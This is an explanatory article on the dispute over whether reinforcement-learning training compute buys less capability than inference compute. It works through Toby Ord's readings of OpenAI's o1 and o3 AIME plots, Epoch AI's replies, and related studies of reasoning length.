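# Does RL training compute buy less than inference compute? The dispute over OpenAI's o1 and o3 plots

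## Reinforcement learning, longer thinking and the o1 plots

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The first stage of training, and for years by far the most expensive, is pre-training. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) so that it gets a little better at predicting each next token in an enormous body of human-written text. For several years developers improved their models mainly by using ever more computation, or "compute", for pre-training.

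In September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced o1, generally counted as the first reasoning model. It also introduced two further ways to use compute. A developer can use more in a later stage of training, where the model practises on hard problems by reinforcement learning (RL), or after training, by having the model write out more intermediate work before it answers each question. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, calls these RL-scaling and inference-scaling in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), and argues that RL-scaling yields a much smaller gain than inference-scaling for the same multiplication of compute.

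### Training on checkable answers

In RL, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts rather than by imitating examples. To train a reasoning model, the developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics problems with known numerical results or programming tasks that come with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program marks each final answer right or wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the kind of text that led to right answers becomes more likely and the kind that led to wrong answers becomes less likely. This process repeats with new batches of problems for as long as the developer funds it.

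Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI compute and benchmarks, used Microsoft's technical report to reconstruct the RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft model. The stage ran for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem, which makes about 46,000 attempts. If the average attempt was 10,000 tokens long, as Epoch AI assumes, the model wrote about 460 million tokens, and the stage used less than 0.01% as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with scores close to o1's, needed about 2 trillion tokens and roughly 20% as much compute as pre-training its base model. OpenAI has published no such figures for o1 or o3.

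The base model is the model before RL training, and the reasoning model is the result of that training. The distinction is not exact, because some developers train the base model to imitate written-out solutions before starting RL.

Chat models were trained with a kind of RL before o1. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* contrasts this with the training of the o-series, which the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese likened to that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. In both, the goal is definite and the system can try for it repeatedly, so the method suits mathematics and programming. On writing style or summaries, where no program can mark the result right or wrong, o1 did no better than OpenAI's earlier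 GPT-4o and sometimes did worse.

### Chain of thought and the price of a token

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, the model learned through RL to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when the current one fails. All of these habits use tokens. A model that checks its working will be right more often than one that answers immediately, so training that rewards right answers tends to favour longer text, even if it doesn't reward length itself. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this growth as the default outcome of heavy RL and notes a strong correlation between longer responses and better results. It adds that some researchers are working on getting the improvement without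 the length.

Longer outputs cost more money because the computer must run the text so far through the model's network for each new token. Ten times as many tokens therefore take about ten times as much compute, or somewhat more, because the text to take into account keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with its "extended thinking" switched on as without it.

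In this literature, "thinking longer" means only that the model generates more tokens in its chain of thought, which uses more inference compute per question. A user can also use more inference compute by asking the same question many times and picking one of the answers, but that is a different method with its own returns.

### The twin plots of September 2024

OpenAI illustrated the two kinds of scaling with results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for the strongest US high-school students. Each exam has 15 problems, so each problem is worth about 6.7 percentage points. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can mark the exam instantly.

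The measure on the plots is pass@1, the share of problems that the model solves in a single attempt. Because a model may solve a problem on one try and miss it on the next, testers usually average over many tries, which is why o1 could score 11.1 problems out of 15, or 74%, on the 2024 papers. GPT-4o scored 9% on the same measure in OpenAI's table, though the text of the post gives 12%. A related measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. It cannot fall as k grows, but in practice somebody still has to pick out the correct attempt. OpenAI tried two ways of choosing. A majority vote among 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

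The picture itself consists of two scatter plots side by side, both with pass@1 accuracy on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis of the left panel is "train-time compute" and that of the right panel "test-time compute", OpenAI's term for inference compute. In each panel the dots climb from lower left to upper right, close to a straight line. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI removed the numbers from them. (It later published a version with relative figures, which Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the preprint of his essay, reproduces.)

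The left panel plots reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's sentence above the figure equates train-time compute with "more reinforcement learning", and every later participant in the dispute has read it that way, although The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, mistook the panel for a plot of pre-training in early commentary on o1. Because the numbers are missing, readers also can't tell how far apart the two axes are in absolute terms. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the LessWrong forum, pointed out that a company can afford to put tens or hundreds of millions of dollars into training, so the two panels probably cover very different amounts of compute.

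### The training plot from the o3 launch

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3, o1's successor, and nearly 19 minutes into the livestream the presenters showed another plot of AIME accuracy. Its single panel shows accuracy rising over the course of o1's training and continuing to rise with o3. The o1 points span three orders of magnitude on the horizontal axis, and o3 adds one more. The presenters did not explain this axis aloud. Epoch AI concludes that it most likely measures RL training compute alone, for two reasons. The earliest o1 point, with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, already scores about 25%, which would be hard to believe of a model with so little total training. And if the axis included pre-training, OpenAI would have had to build many versions of o1 on partly trained base models just to make the plot.

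*Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) describes "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning", so the difference between o1's and o3's headline scores reflects both increases. Separating their effects requires the plots. Both models are now old, and OpenAI has withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT, but people still argue about these plots because the company has published few others like them.

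### Slopes on a logarithmic axis

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. Most readers know such axes from charts of computer chips, where the *vertical* axis is logarithmic and a straight line means exponential growth. When the *horizontal* axis shows compute on a logarithmic scale, a straight line means that equal gains require exponentially increasing amounts of compute. Ord made this point about o1 early on in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), where he complained that many people had misread the plots as better news than they were.

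Take an invented model that scores 20% with one unit of compute and gains 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase. It reaches 35% with 10 units, 50% with 100 and 65% with 1,000. A gain of 45 points has cost 1,000 times the original compute, and the last 15 points alone took 900 of the 1,000 units. The slope of this line is 15 points per order of magnitude. In general, if the slope is b points per order of magnitude, a gain of g points requires multiplying compute by

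10^(g/b)

which for the invented model is 10^(45/15), or 10^3.

Because b is in the exponent, halving the slope squares the multiple of compute required. With half the slope, 7.5 points, the same 45 points would require 10^6, or a million, times as much compute. A plot without numbers can still support an argument because the formula contains only ratios of compute. Somebody who knows how wide a factor of ten is on the page can read off a slope without knowing how much compute any dot stands for.

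A better model can also shift the whole line to the left, so that every score takes, for example, a third of the compute it did. This saving is a constant factor, so gaining another 15 points still takes ten times as much compute. With a steeper line, the saving grows as the score rises. Ord's example of a steeper line comes from chess-like games, where alpha-beta pruning, a method for skipping moves that cannot matter, halves the exponent in the compute needed to search ahead and so doubles the slope.

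### Why the line cannot stay straight

An exam score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight-line trend must bend somewhere. The AIME problems vary in difficulty, and each can be thought of as having a level of compute around which the model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. With very little compute, the model can solve hardly any problems, and a tenfold increase adds almost nothing to the score. In the middle range, the same increase lets the model solve many more problems, so the score climbs quickly. Near the top, only a few hard problems remain, and the score climbs slowly again. The score therefore follows a flattened S when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

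The middle of an S-curve looks almost straight. For the logistic curve, the usual formula for this shape, the slope at a score p is proportional to p(1−p). That product is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.16 at 20% and 80%, but less than 0.05 at 5% and 95%. A few slightly noisy points between 20% and 80% will therefore fit a straight line fairly well, even though the curve is several times flatter near either end. Ord takes the points in both o1 panels to lie on the central part of a larger S-curve.

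The same shape also appears outside reasoning models. Forethought's essay compares the o1 plots with results from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Bradley Brown and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Their curves also look straight from about 20% to about 80% and bend outside that range. For some combinations of model and benchmark, the S-curve levels off well below 100%, and more compute of the same kind stops helping.

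### Paid once, or paid at every use

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time the model answers a question. If training a model costs T, its users ask N questions over its lifetime, and each answer costs c in inference compute, the average cost of an answer is T/N + c. More users reduce T/N but don't change c. With hundreds of millions of customers, even a very expensive training run costs little per customer, but if good answers need chains of thought ten times as long, each customer costs ten times as much to serve. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) adds that the large AI companies were already starting to use more compute to serve models than to train them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), though a reply to Ord, accepts this difference between training and inference.

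Ord published that essay on 3 October 2025. It makes one of the two disputed claims, that the first reasoning models improved on their base models mostly through longer chains of thought, which RL made usable, and only to a minor extent through better answers at the same length. Ho and Berg had earlier suggested a roughly even split between reasoning training and inference. The other claim appeared on 20 October in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, where Ord reads the slope of the left o1 panel as half that of the right one. By the squaring described above, RL training compute would then have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100-fold more inference compute.

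Epoch AI answered both in February 2026. It called the evidence on RL-scaling thin and argued that the price of any given level of capability falls fast enough to make the inference burden temporary. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt separates using more compute on the same task from using more because the task is bigger. Commenters in the forum threads under Ord's essays objected that RL training raises the plateau, so a newer model with a large inference budget can reach performance that an older one would not reach at any budget.

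## Ord's case that RL compute buys half as much per order of magnitude

Ord had compared a base model with a reasoning model, but he had not studied how ten times as much RL compute would change the reasoning model. He raised that question at the end of his essay of 3 October 2025. He expected the inference curve, which plots score against tokens per answer, to move up or to the left, and perhaps to change its slope. But he doubted that outsiders could measure the effect, because each new public model also contains improvements unrelated to RL.

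Ord published *How Well Does RL Scale?* 17 days later, answering this question mostly from OpenAI's own plots. In the comments under the LessWrong copy, he said he was prompted by two objections. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had argued that RL makes models much better at the same token budget. Josh You of Epoch AI had argued that the rise in token budgets was a one-off and that further gains would come from scaling RL. If either is right, a developer can pay for better reasoning mostly once, during training. Ord thinks most of the benefit arrives only when the developer also pays for longer answers at every use. To argue this for later models as well as the first ones, he needed to work out how much inference compute gives the same improvement as a given amount of RL compute.

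Ord's exchange rate gives the multiple of RL training compute that would produce the same gain as a given multiple of inference compute. It does not measure what either would cost in dollars. Ord deposited the essay in Oxford's research archive in January 2026 as a preprint, without peer review. In the abstract there, he writes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference "typically" takes 10,000 times more RL compute.

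### From two panels to 10,000-fold

The calculation starts with the widths of the two o1 panels. The panels have the same vertical axis, but readers can compare their slopes by eye only if the horizontal axes also cover the same number of orders of magnitude. Ord judged in October that both cover almost exactly two, and the labelled version of the figure in his preprint confirms this.

In the right panel, o1's accuracy on AIME rises from roughly 20% to 80% as inference compute grows 100-fold, or 30 percentage points per order of magnitude. In the left panel, a 100-fold increase in RL training compute raises accuracy from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per order of magnitude. Ord describes the left slope as "almost exactly half" the right one. He works with the angle of the lines; the per-order figures here are calculated from his readings.

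The left panel doesn't show a climb from 20% to 80%, so Ord extends its line. At half the slope, the same 60-point climb needs four orders of magnitude more compute instead of two, a factor of 10,000. Ord calls this round number a rule of thumb. A slope of 15 points per order of magnitude would give a factor of 10,000, but a slope of 16.5 points would need only 3.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4,300.

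Suppose a developer wants to raise a model's AIME score from 50% to 80%. Ord's slopes imply that the developer could do this either by letting the model write 10 times as many tokens per answer, or by keeping answers the same length and training with 100 times as much RL compute.

Using the climb from 20% to 80% as the measure also makes benchmarks easier to compare, because the S-curve is nearly straight in that range. Comparing a rise from 2% to 10% on one test with a rise from 45% to 60% on another would mix up the effect of compute with the effect of the curve's shape.

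### Inference slopes on other models and benchmarks

Ord says that a climb from 20% to 80% for 100 times more inference is "pretty typical", and he gives two further examples. The first is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of problems that imitates the real exam. Ord used data that Ho and Berg at Epoch AI had collected for a different purpose. He plotted accuracy against the number of tokens on a logarithmic axis and found that the points followed a straight line, with almost exactly the same slope as the o1 inference panel. The model and problems differ from those in the o1 panel, but the problems are still competition mathematics.

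His second example is ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of small visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. The puzzles are easy for most people but were difficult for language models for a long time. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, publishes a chart of scores on which many of OpenAI's reasoning models appear several times, each time with a different number of tokens. Dashed lines connect the points for each family of models. They run roughly parallel to a reference line Ord added, which rises from 20% to 80% over a factor of 100.

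Ord allows for exceptions. With some combinations of model, benchmark and method of spending inference compute, the score levels off below 80%, and with others the slope is different, "often worse". He writes that the usual slope is most common on benchmarks that demand a lot of reasoning. In October he wrote that the right panel of the o1 plot "almost certainly" shows the usual climb, but he dropped the qualification in the preprint, where he could reproduce the labelled axes.

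Both examples make it more likely that 30 points per order of magnitude is a normal return to inference, but neither has RL training compute on an axis, so they are not evidence of what a normal return to RL is. On the exceptions, where extra inference does worse than usual, the gap between the two kinds of scaling would be narrower than on AIME, unless RL also did worse there. Ord could not check this because, as far as he knows, OpenAI has published RL training curves only for AIME.

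### The o3 launch plot

Ord's other direct evidence for the RL slope is the plot from the o3 launch video, which uses another version of AIME. He reads a rise from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL training compute, the last of them for o3. That is 62 points, or an average of 15.5 per order of magnitude, close to the 16.5 from the left o1 panel. He also drew a line on the plot with the slope his rule requires, 60 points for a factor of 10,000, and it matched the trend.

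This plot covers twice as many orders of magnitude as the o1 panels, so almost the whole climb from 20% to 80% lies within the data, and Ord no longer has to extend a short line to twice its length. The plot also continues from o1 to o3. If o3's RL training had been much more effective than o1's per order of magnitude, the last part of the plot should have been visibly steeper, but Ord reads it as a continuation of the old trend.

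Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* describes the same plot in nearly the same way but is more hopeful. The o1 and o3 curves look fairly similar to those from pre-training, where performance also improves steadily with the logarithm of compute, and a figure in DeepSeek's R1 paper shows accuracy rising with the number of RL training steps in roughly the same way. Epoch AI therefore thought that the next few increases in RL compute could bring dramatic improvements. Ord doesn't dispute the steady rise, but he objects that it is gentle, which he could only show by comparing the RL line with the inference line.

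### RL compute measured in tokens

The two slopes give a general conversion. Suppose that inference yields b points per order of magnitude and RL yields b/2. Multiplying RL compute by R then gains (b/2) log₁₀ R points, and multiplying inference compute by I gains b log₁₀ I. The two gains are equal when

I = √R

so a 10-fold increase in RL compute is worth about 3.2 times more inference, which Ord rounds to 3. A 100-fold increase is worth 10 times more inference, and a 10,000-fold increase is worth 100 times more. The benchmark's own slope, b, has dropped out. The rule could therefore hold on benchmarks with quite different slopes, provided that the RL slope is always half the inference slope.

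This lets Ord test the rule on pairs of models even where OpenAI has published no RL training curve. If more RL shifts the inference curve to the left without changing its slope, the horizontal distance between the old and new curves is the same at every score. The whole improvement can then be measured by how many times more tokens the older model needs to match the newer one. Ord had noted on 3 October that the slopes on the ARC-AGI leaderboard usually stay the same from model to model.

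He had used such a reading once before, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), where he estimated that the released o1 reached a given ARC-AGI score at about a third of the cost of the earlier o1-preview and o1-mini. He also complained that nobody could compare o1 and o3 properly, because the published results didn't include tests of both at the same inference cost. He asked for charts on which the curves of successive models overlap horizontally.

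OpenAI published charts of this kind when it launched o3 in April 2025. It had said that o3 used an additional order of magnitude of training compute, which Ord takes to be RL training compute. By his rule, o1 should then need about 3 times as many tokens to match o3, and he measured a horizontal distance of about that size on OpenAI's chart. OpenAI titled the charts "Cost vs performance", but Ord treats the horizontal axis as a count of tokens, which is equivalent only if a token costs the same with both models.

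This is the better test of the token comparisons because OpenAI had disclosed the increase in training compute, which let Ord predict the gap. Comparing the curves at equal scores also lets Ord exclude the part of o3's headline gain that came from its larger inference budget.

Ord's other comparison is between o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. o3 needs about 3 times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same score on both SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing faults in real software projects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) similarly reports that GPT-5 does better than o3 with 50–80% fewer output tokens, which means o3 used between 2 and 5 times as many.

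However, OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL compute it used for GPT-5. Ord writes that the result "would fit the expected pattern" if GPT-5 had 10 times as much as o3. This reasoning assumes the rule and works back to the compute, so GPT-5 is consistent with the rule but doesn't test it. The example is useful mainly because it shows the same threefold gap outside mathematics.

Another difficulty, which Ord himself had raised on 3 October, is that successive public models differ in more than their RL training. Correcting for this would probably strengthen his argument. If better data or a better base model produced part of the threefold saving, then a 10-fold increase in RL compute is worth less than a 3-fold increase in inference compute.

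Under the LessWrong copy, Ord estimated how much RL would contribute if developers kept scaling both kinds of compute. He assumed they would add two orders of magnitude of inference for each one of RL, a ratio he said came from a simple calculation. RL then gets half as many orders of magnitude, and each is worth half as much, so its contribution is a quarter of inference's and 20% of the total. On the o1 slopes, that would be 15 points from RL and 60 from inference. He added that the real choice is more complicated, since a developer pays for RL only once. The 20% also covers only RL's direct effect at a fixed number of tokens, and leaves out whatever RL does to make the longer answers useful.

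### Other laboratories

All of Ord's data on the RL slope comes from OpenAI. He concedes that the pattern is hard to verify elsewhere, because the leading companies usually keep their RL training curves confidential, so he argues indirectly. The other leading labs' base models are roughly as good as OpenAI's, and so are their reasoning models. If one of these labs got notably more from each order of magnitude of RL compute, it should have a clearly better reasoning model, since it started from a similar base model. Ord sees no such lead and concludes that none of them is "scaling notably better than this".

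The argument also requires that the other laboratories had scaled RL about as far as OpenAI, because a company with a steeper slope and less RL compute could have reached similar scores. That is plausible for rivals of similar size, but benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much RL a developer did. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, whose scores are comparable to those of o1 and DeepSeek-R1, used roughly a sixth of R1's RL compute. This is weak evidence about the leading companies, because Nvidia first trained its model to imitate R1's solutions, while those companies had no stronger reasoning model to copy.

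## Ord's case that most gains came from longer thinking

Two months before Ord's essay, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to measure the benefit of reasoning training by estimating how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score. This multiple is known as the compute-equivalent gain. They fitted an S-curve of score against pre-training compute for one family of models and found the point where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. By this measure, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond.

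They could also separate the effects of training and longer thinking in Anthropic's models, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs with extended thinking on or off. They used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model before reasoning training. They attributed the gain from that model to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off to training, and the further gain from turning thinking on to longer thinking. The total gain was around tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Each step contributed roughly half, which is a factor of about 3.2 because compute-equivalent gains multiply.

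Ho and Berg noted that, even with extended thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet because it did more of its working in the answer. Some of the gain they attributed to training therefore came from these extra tokens. They left this as a source of uncertainty, and Ord used their data to correct for it.

### Comparing the models at equal length

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord observes that 3.7 Sonnet's scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of its output tokens. He compares this line with the score of the base model, for which he also uses the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet. The base model scores slightly less than the line predicts for an answer of its length. This gap is the RL boost, the improvement that remains when both models write the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement comes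 from moving up the line, from the base model's answer length to the longest chains of thought.

He did this for GPQA Diamond, OTIS Mock AIME and MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in a collection of high-school competition mathematics).

| Benchmark | RL boost (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Total (points) | Share from inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 34 | 82% |
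| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 49 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the line for 3.7 Sonnet passes 6 points above the base model. Chains of thought up to 30 times as long raise its score another 28 points along that line. Longer thinking therefore accounts for 28 of the 34 points gained, or 82%.

These figures also imply a slope, which Ord doesn't calculate. A factor of 30 is about 1.48 orders of magnitude, so a gain of 28 points over that range is about 19 points per order of magnitude. At that slope, the 6-point RL boost equals the gain from 0.32 orders of magnitude more tokens, or about twice as many. By the same arithmetic, the RL boost equals the gain from about 1.4 times as many tokens on OTIS Mock AIME and at least 4 times as many on GPQA Diamond.

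The 82% therefore applies only to the longest chains. If 3.7 Sonnet writes twice as much as the base model, the line implies that training and tokens contribute about equally to the improvement on MATH level 5. At five times the length, tokens account for about 69%. Extended thinking lengthens answers far more than this, so most of the improvement with it switched on comes from tokens.

Ho and Berg disagree with Ord partly because they count the gain from longer answers differently. If 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off lies on Ord's line, and its answers are two to three times as long as the base model's, it should score 12 to 15 points higher than the base model. Ho and Berg's method would credit that whole gain, 35 to 45% of the 34 points, to training. Ord credits training with only 6 points and longer answers with the rest. The remaining disagreement probably comes from the unit of measurement,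 because a gain of a few points can correspond to a large multiple of pre-training compute where the fitted S-curve is nearly flat.

### The assumed base model and the straight line

Anthropic describes 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5 Sonnet, which leaves open whether RL was the only upgrade. Ord argues that if Anthropic also improved the model in other ways before the RL stage, some of the 6 points came from those improvements and RL contributed even less, which would strengthen his conclusion.

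That is right if the unknown base model's answers were about as long as 3.5 Sonnet's. If they were already longer, part of the climb along the line happened before any RL, and the gain from using more tokens would shrink too, so the percentages could shift in either direction.

Even the briefest mode of 3.7 Sonnet produces about twice as much text as the base model, so Ord has to extend his straight line to shorter lengths to compare them at equal length. On a test where the base model scores close to 0%, in the flat part of the S-curve, the extended line gives too low a score for the reasoning model, which makes the RL boost look too small.

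Ord concedes that this explains some of the extreme 92% on OTIS Mock AIME. He tried several S-curves in place of the line, and with each one the RL boost was still substantially smaller than the gain from tokens. It also multiplied the score by less than the tokens did. The ranking of the two contributions is therefore more reliable than the exact share, which could also change on another scale such as log-odds.

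The trend can also fail when outputs get too long. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports on three models trained to write at various lengths, in two task domains. Accuracy on a single attempt rose with length and then fell. The models' most common answers kept improving, but individual attempts varied more widely around those answers. How much of a gain comes from tokens therefore depends on whether the developer stops increasing length near the best point.

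Ord's method also assumes that the number of tokens determines a model's score, but an experiment on another model suggests that it doesn't. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's solutions. They made it skip its thinking stage by filling that stage with one sentence saying that the thinking was finished. On problems from the 2023 AMC, an easier contest than AIME, with a budget of 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% when it started thinking as usual and had to answer at the limit.

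The 22-point difference, for one model at one budget, is larger than any RL boost in Ord's table. Cutting a model off mid-thought is more disruptive than turning off Claude's thinking. But an RL boost measured at the base model's output length still depends on how the tester shortens the reasoning model's output.

### Evidence from other models

Ord said the obvious next step was to look at models from other companies. An exact repetition of his decomposition is hard to find, and the closest studies each differ from it in some important way.

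*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with its base model, DeepSeek-V3, at equal token budgets. It did the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off. The thinking and non-thinking models did about equally well on MATH-500, another set of competition problems. The thinking models did better on the 2024 AIME, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME.

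The MATH-500 result fits the small boost Ord attributes to RL. The AIME results seem to fit less well, since his smallest boost was on AIME-style problems. But the comparison uses pass@k, so the non-thinking model can spend its budget on many short attempts, while the thinking model makes fewer, longer ones. The gap between the models therefore includes the benefit of being able to use a long chain of thought, which Ord counts under inference.

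The model pairs also don't isolate the effect of RL. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has had reasoning training whether thinking is on or off. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1, so V3 had already learned some of R1's behavior. It also notes that R1's training included more than RL.

Shojaee and colleagues also could not tell whether the gap widened because the problems were harder or because of contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data. People did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but the models did worse, which suggests that the models may have seen some of the 2024 problems in training. The researchers therefore turned to puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which they could make harder by adding pieces. At equal budgets, the non-thinking models matched or beat the thinking models on the easiest puzzles, the thinking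 models did better on those of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed on the hardest. The advantage at a fixed budget therefore varies a good deal with difficulty, so three benchmarks can't provide a general figure for it.

Ma and colleagues found a case where the split between gains from training and gains from longer thinking looks very different from Ord's. On two benchmarks of formal theorem proving, where software checks each proof, their model did as well without its thinking stage as with it, using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. In both modes it scored far higher than Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model with the same architecture, so nearly all of the improvement remained without the long thinking. However, the model was trained by imitation, not RL, and the comparison with the ordinary model did not hold the number of tokens equal, a weakness Ord also found in Ho and Berg's estimate.

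*Scale or Reason?* (2025) does count compute, again for models that learned to reason by imitation. Their answers were 7 to 15 times as long as those of ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size. When both kinds learned from general-purpose data, no reasoning model matched an ordinary one trained with the same compute. On open-ended mathematics, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as a reasoning model with 1.5 billion and took less compute to train. This supports Ord's complaint about comparing models without counting their tokens, though it provides little evidence about RL.

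In small RL experiments reported in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), the methods that lengthened a model's answers most also raised its accuracy most. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, made answers 14% longer and raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while the paper's own method, LEAF, made answers 60% longer and raised accuracy by 4.2 points. This correlation fits Ord's case, but better training could have caused both the extra length and the extra accuracy.

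*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) offers a counterexample. A 1.5-billion-parameter model became more accurate and wrote notably shorter answers when training rewarded brevity only in correct answers. None of the gain in accuracy can have come from extra tokens. But the model had already learned to reason at length, so the training may mostly have removed unnecessary reasoning.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been unusually wordy. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic made the reasoning of the model's successor, Claude Sonnet 4, much more concise. The 30-fold increase in length may therefore overstate how much longer a more concise model's reasoning would have to be for the same improvement.

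### Crediting a joint effect

Even with better measurements, the phrase "from inference-scaling" would be a problem. The 28-point gain on MATH level 5 required both the longer chains and the training that made them useful, so how much of the gain is credited to each depends on which is counted first. The table below gives each score relative to the base model's, with x for a number missing from Ord's data.

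| | Answers of the base model's length | Answers 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | x |
| Reasoning model | 6 | 34 |

Ord counts the gain from training first, at the original output length, and then the gain from letting the trained model write 30 times as much. This credits training with 6 points and the extra tokens with 28. The reverse order credits the extra tokens with whatever the base model would gain from writing 30 times as much, and training with the rest of the 34 points. If the base model would gain nothing, this order credits training with the entire improvement. If it would gain 28 points, both orders give Ord's split.

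A standard compromise in game theory, the Shapley value, averages the two orders. Training then gets (6 + 34 − x)/2 points, which is 20 of the 34 if x is zero and exactly half if x is 6. So if the base model would gain less than 6 points from the longer answers, this way of sharing the credit gives most of it to RL. (Neither Ord nor Epoch AI makes this calculation.)

The value of x also depends on how the base model uses the extra tokens. It could ramble on in a single answer or make many separate attempts. Whether enough attempts could replace RL altogether is a separate dispute. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of such comparisons, notes that training changes which uses of inference compute are productive. Results from R1 and similar models are therefore not evidence that longer output would help any other model as much.

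Ord's order is reasonable for his purposes, because he wants to know how much of the gain carries a cost at every use. In his later preprint, he estimates that the first reasoning models cost roughly 1.01 times as much to train in total as their base models, but about 30 times as much per answer when used at full length. In a caption there, he words the finding more carefully than in the October title: "most of the benefits of RL *require* the use of many more tokens" (emphasis added). Epoch AI accepts this version and agrees that the gains from RL come largely with longer chains of thought.

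One could just as well credit training for the models' improvement, and Ord sometimes does. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he wrote that "a lot of recent capability gain has come from RL". This is compatible with the October essay only if he assigns credit differently in the two pieces.

The percentages don't show how a developer should divide its next budget, because they describe the step from no reasoning training to some, whereas that decision depends on what the next doubling of each kind of compute would add. In the same thread, Ord suggested a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2 between compute for pre-training, RL and inference, based on how much each improves capabilities per doubling. Inference gets twice as much compute as RL in that ratio, while its share of the credit on MATH level 5 was almost five times as large as RL's.

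## Why RL training might return less for each added order of magnitude

Ord read the factor of two off the plots, which don't show its cause. Knowing the cause would help with prediction, because the shallow slope could be a lasting feature of RL or a result of how OpenAI happened to train o1 and o3. Ord had proposed a possible cause in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published on 19 September 2025, a month before he compared the slopes. He argues there that RL gives a model far less information to learn from than pre-training does for the same compute.

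### One bit per attempt

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pre-training, the model gets some information from every token it predicts. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, and identifying one of them takes roughly 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much per token at the start. Once it has learned how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits. Late in pre-training, the context makes most tokens fairly predictable, and Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits.

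In RL on checkable problems, the grader checks only the final answer, so the model gets at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum for long reasoning in the o1 era, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents working on long software tasks, he guesses a million output tokens per attempt, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

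Dividing 3 bits by these figures gives ratios of 30,000 and 3 million, whereas Ord gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000. By the same division, a ratio of 1,000 corresponds to attempts of only a few hundred tokens.

He cautions that these numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. A developer could also give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. And much of the information in pre-training, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, is of little use.

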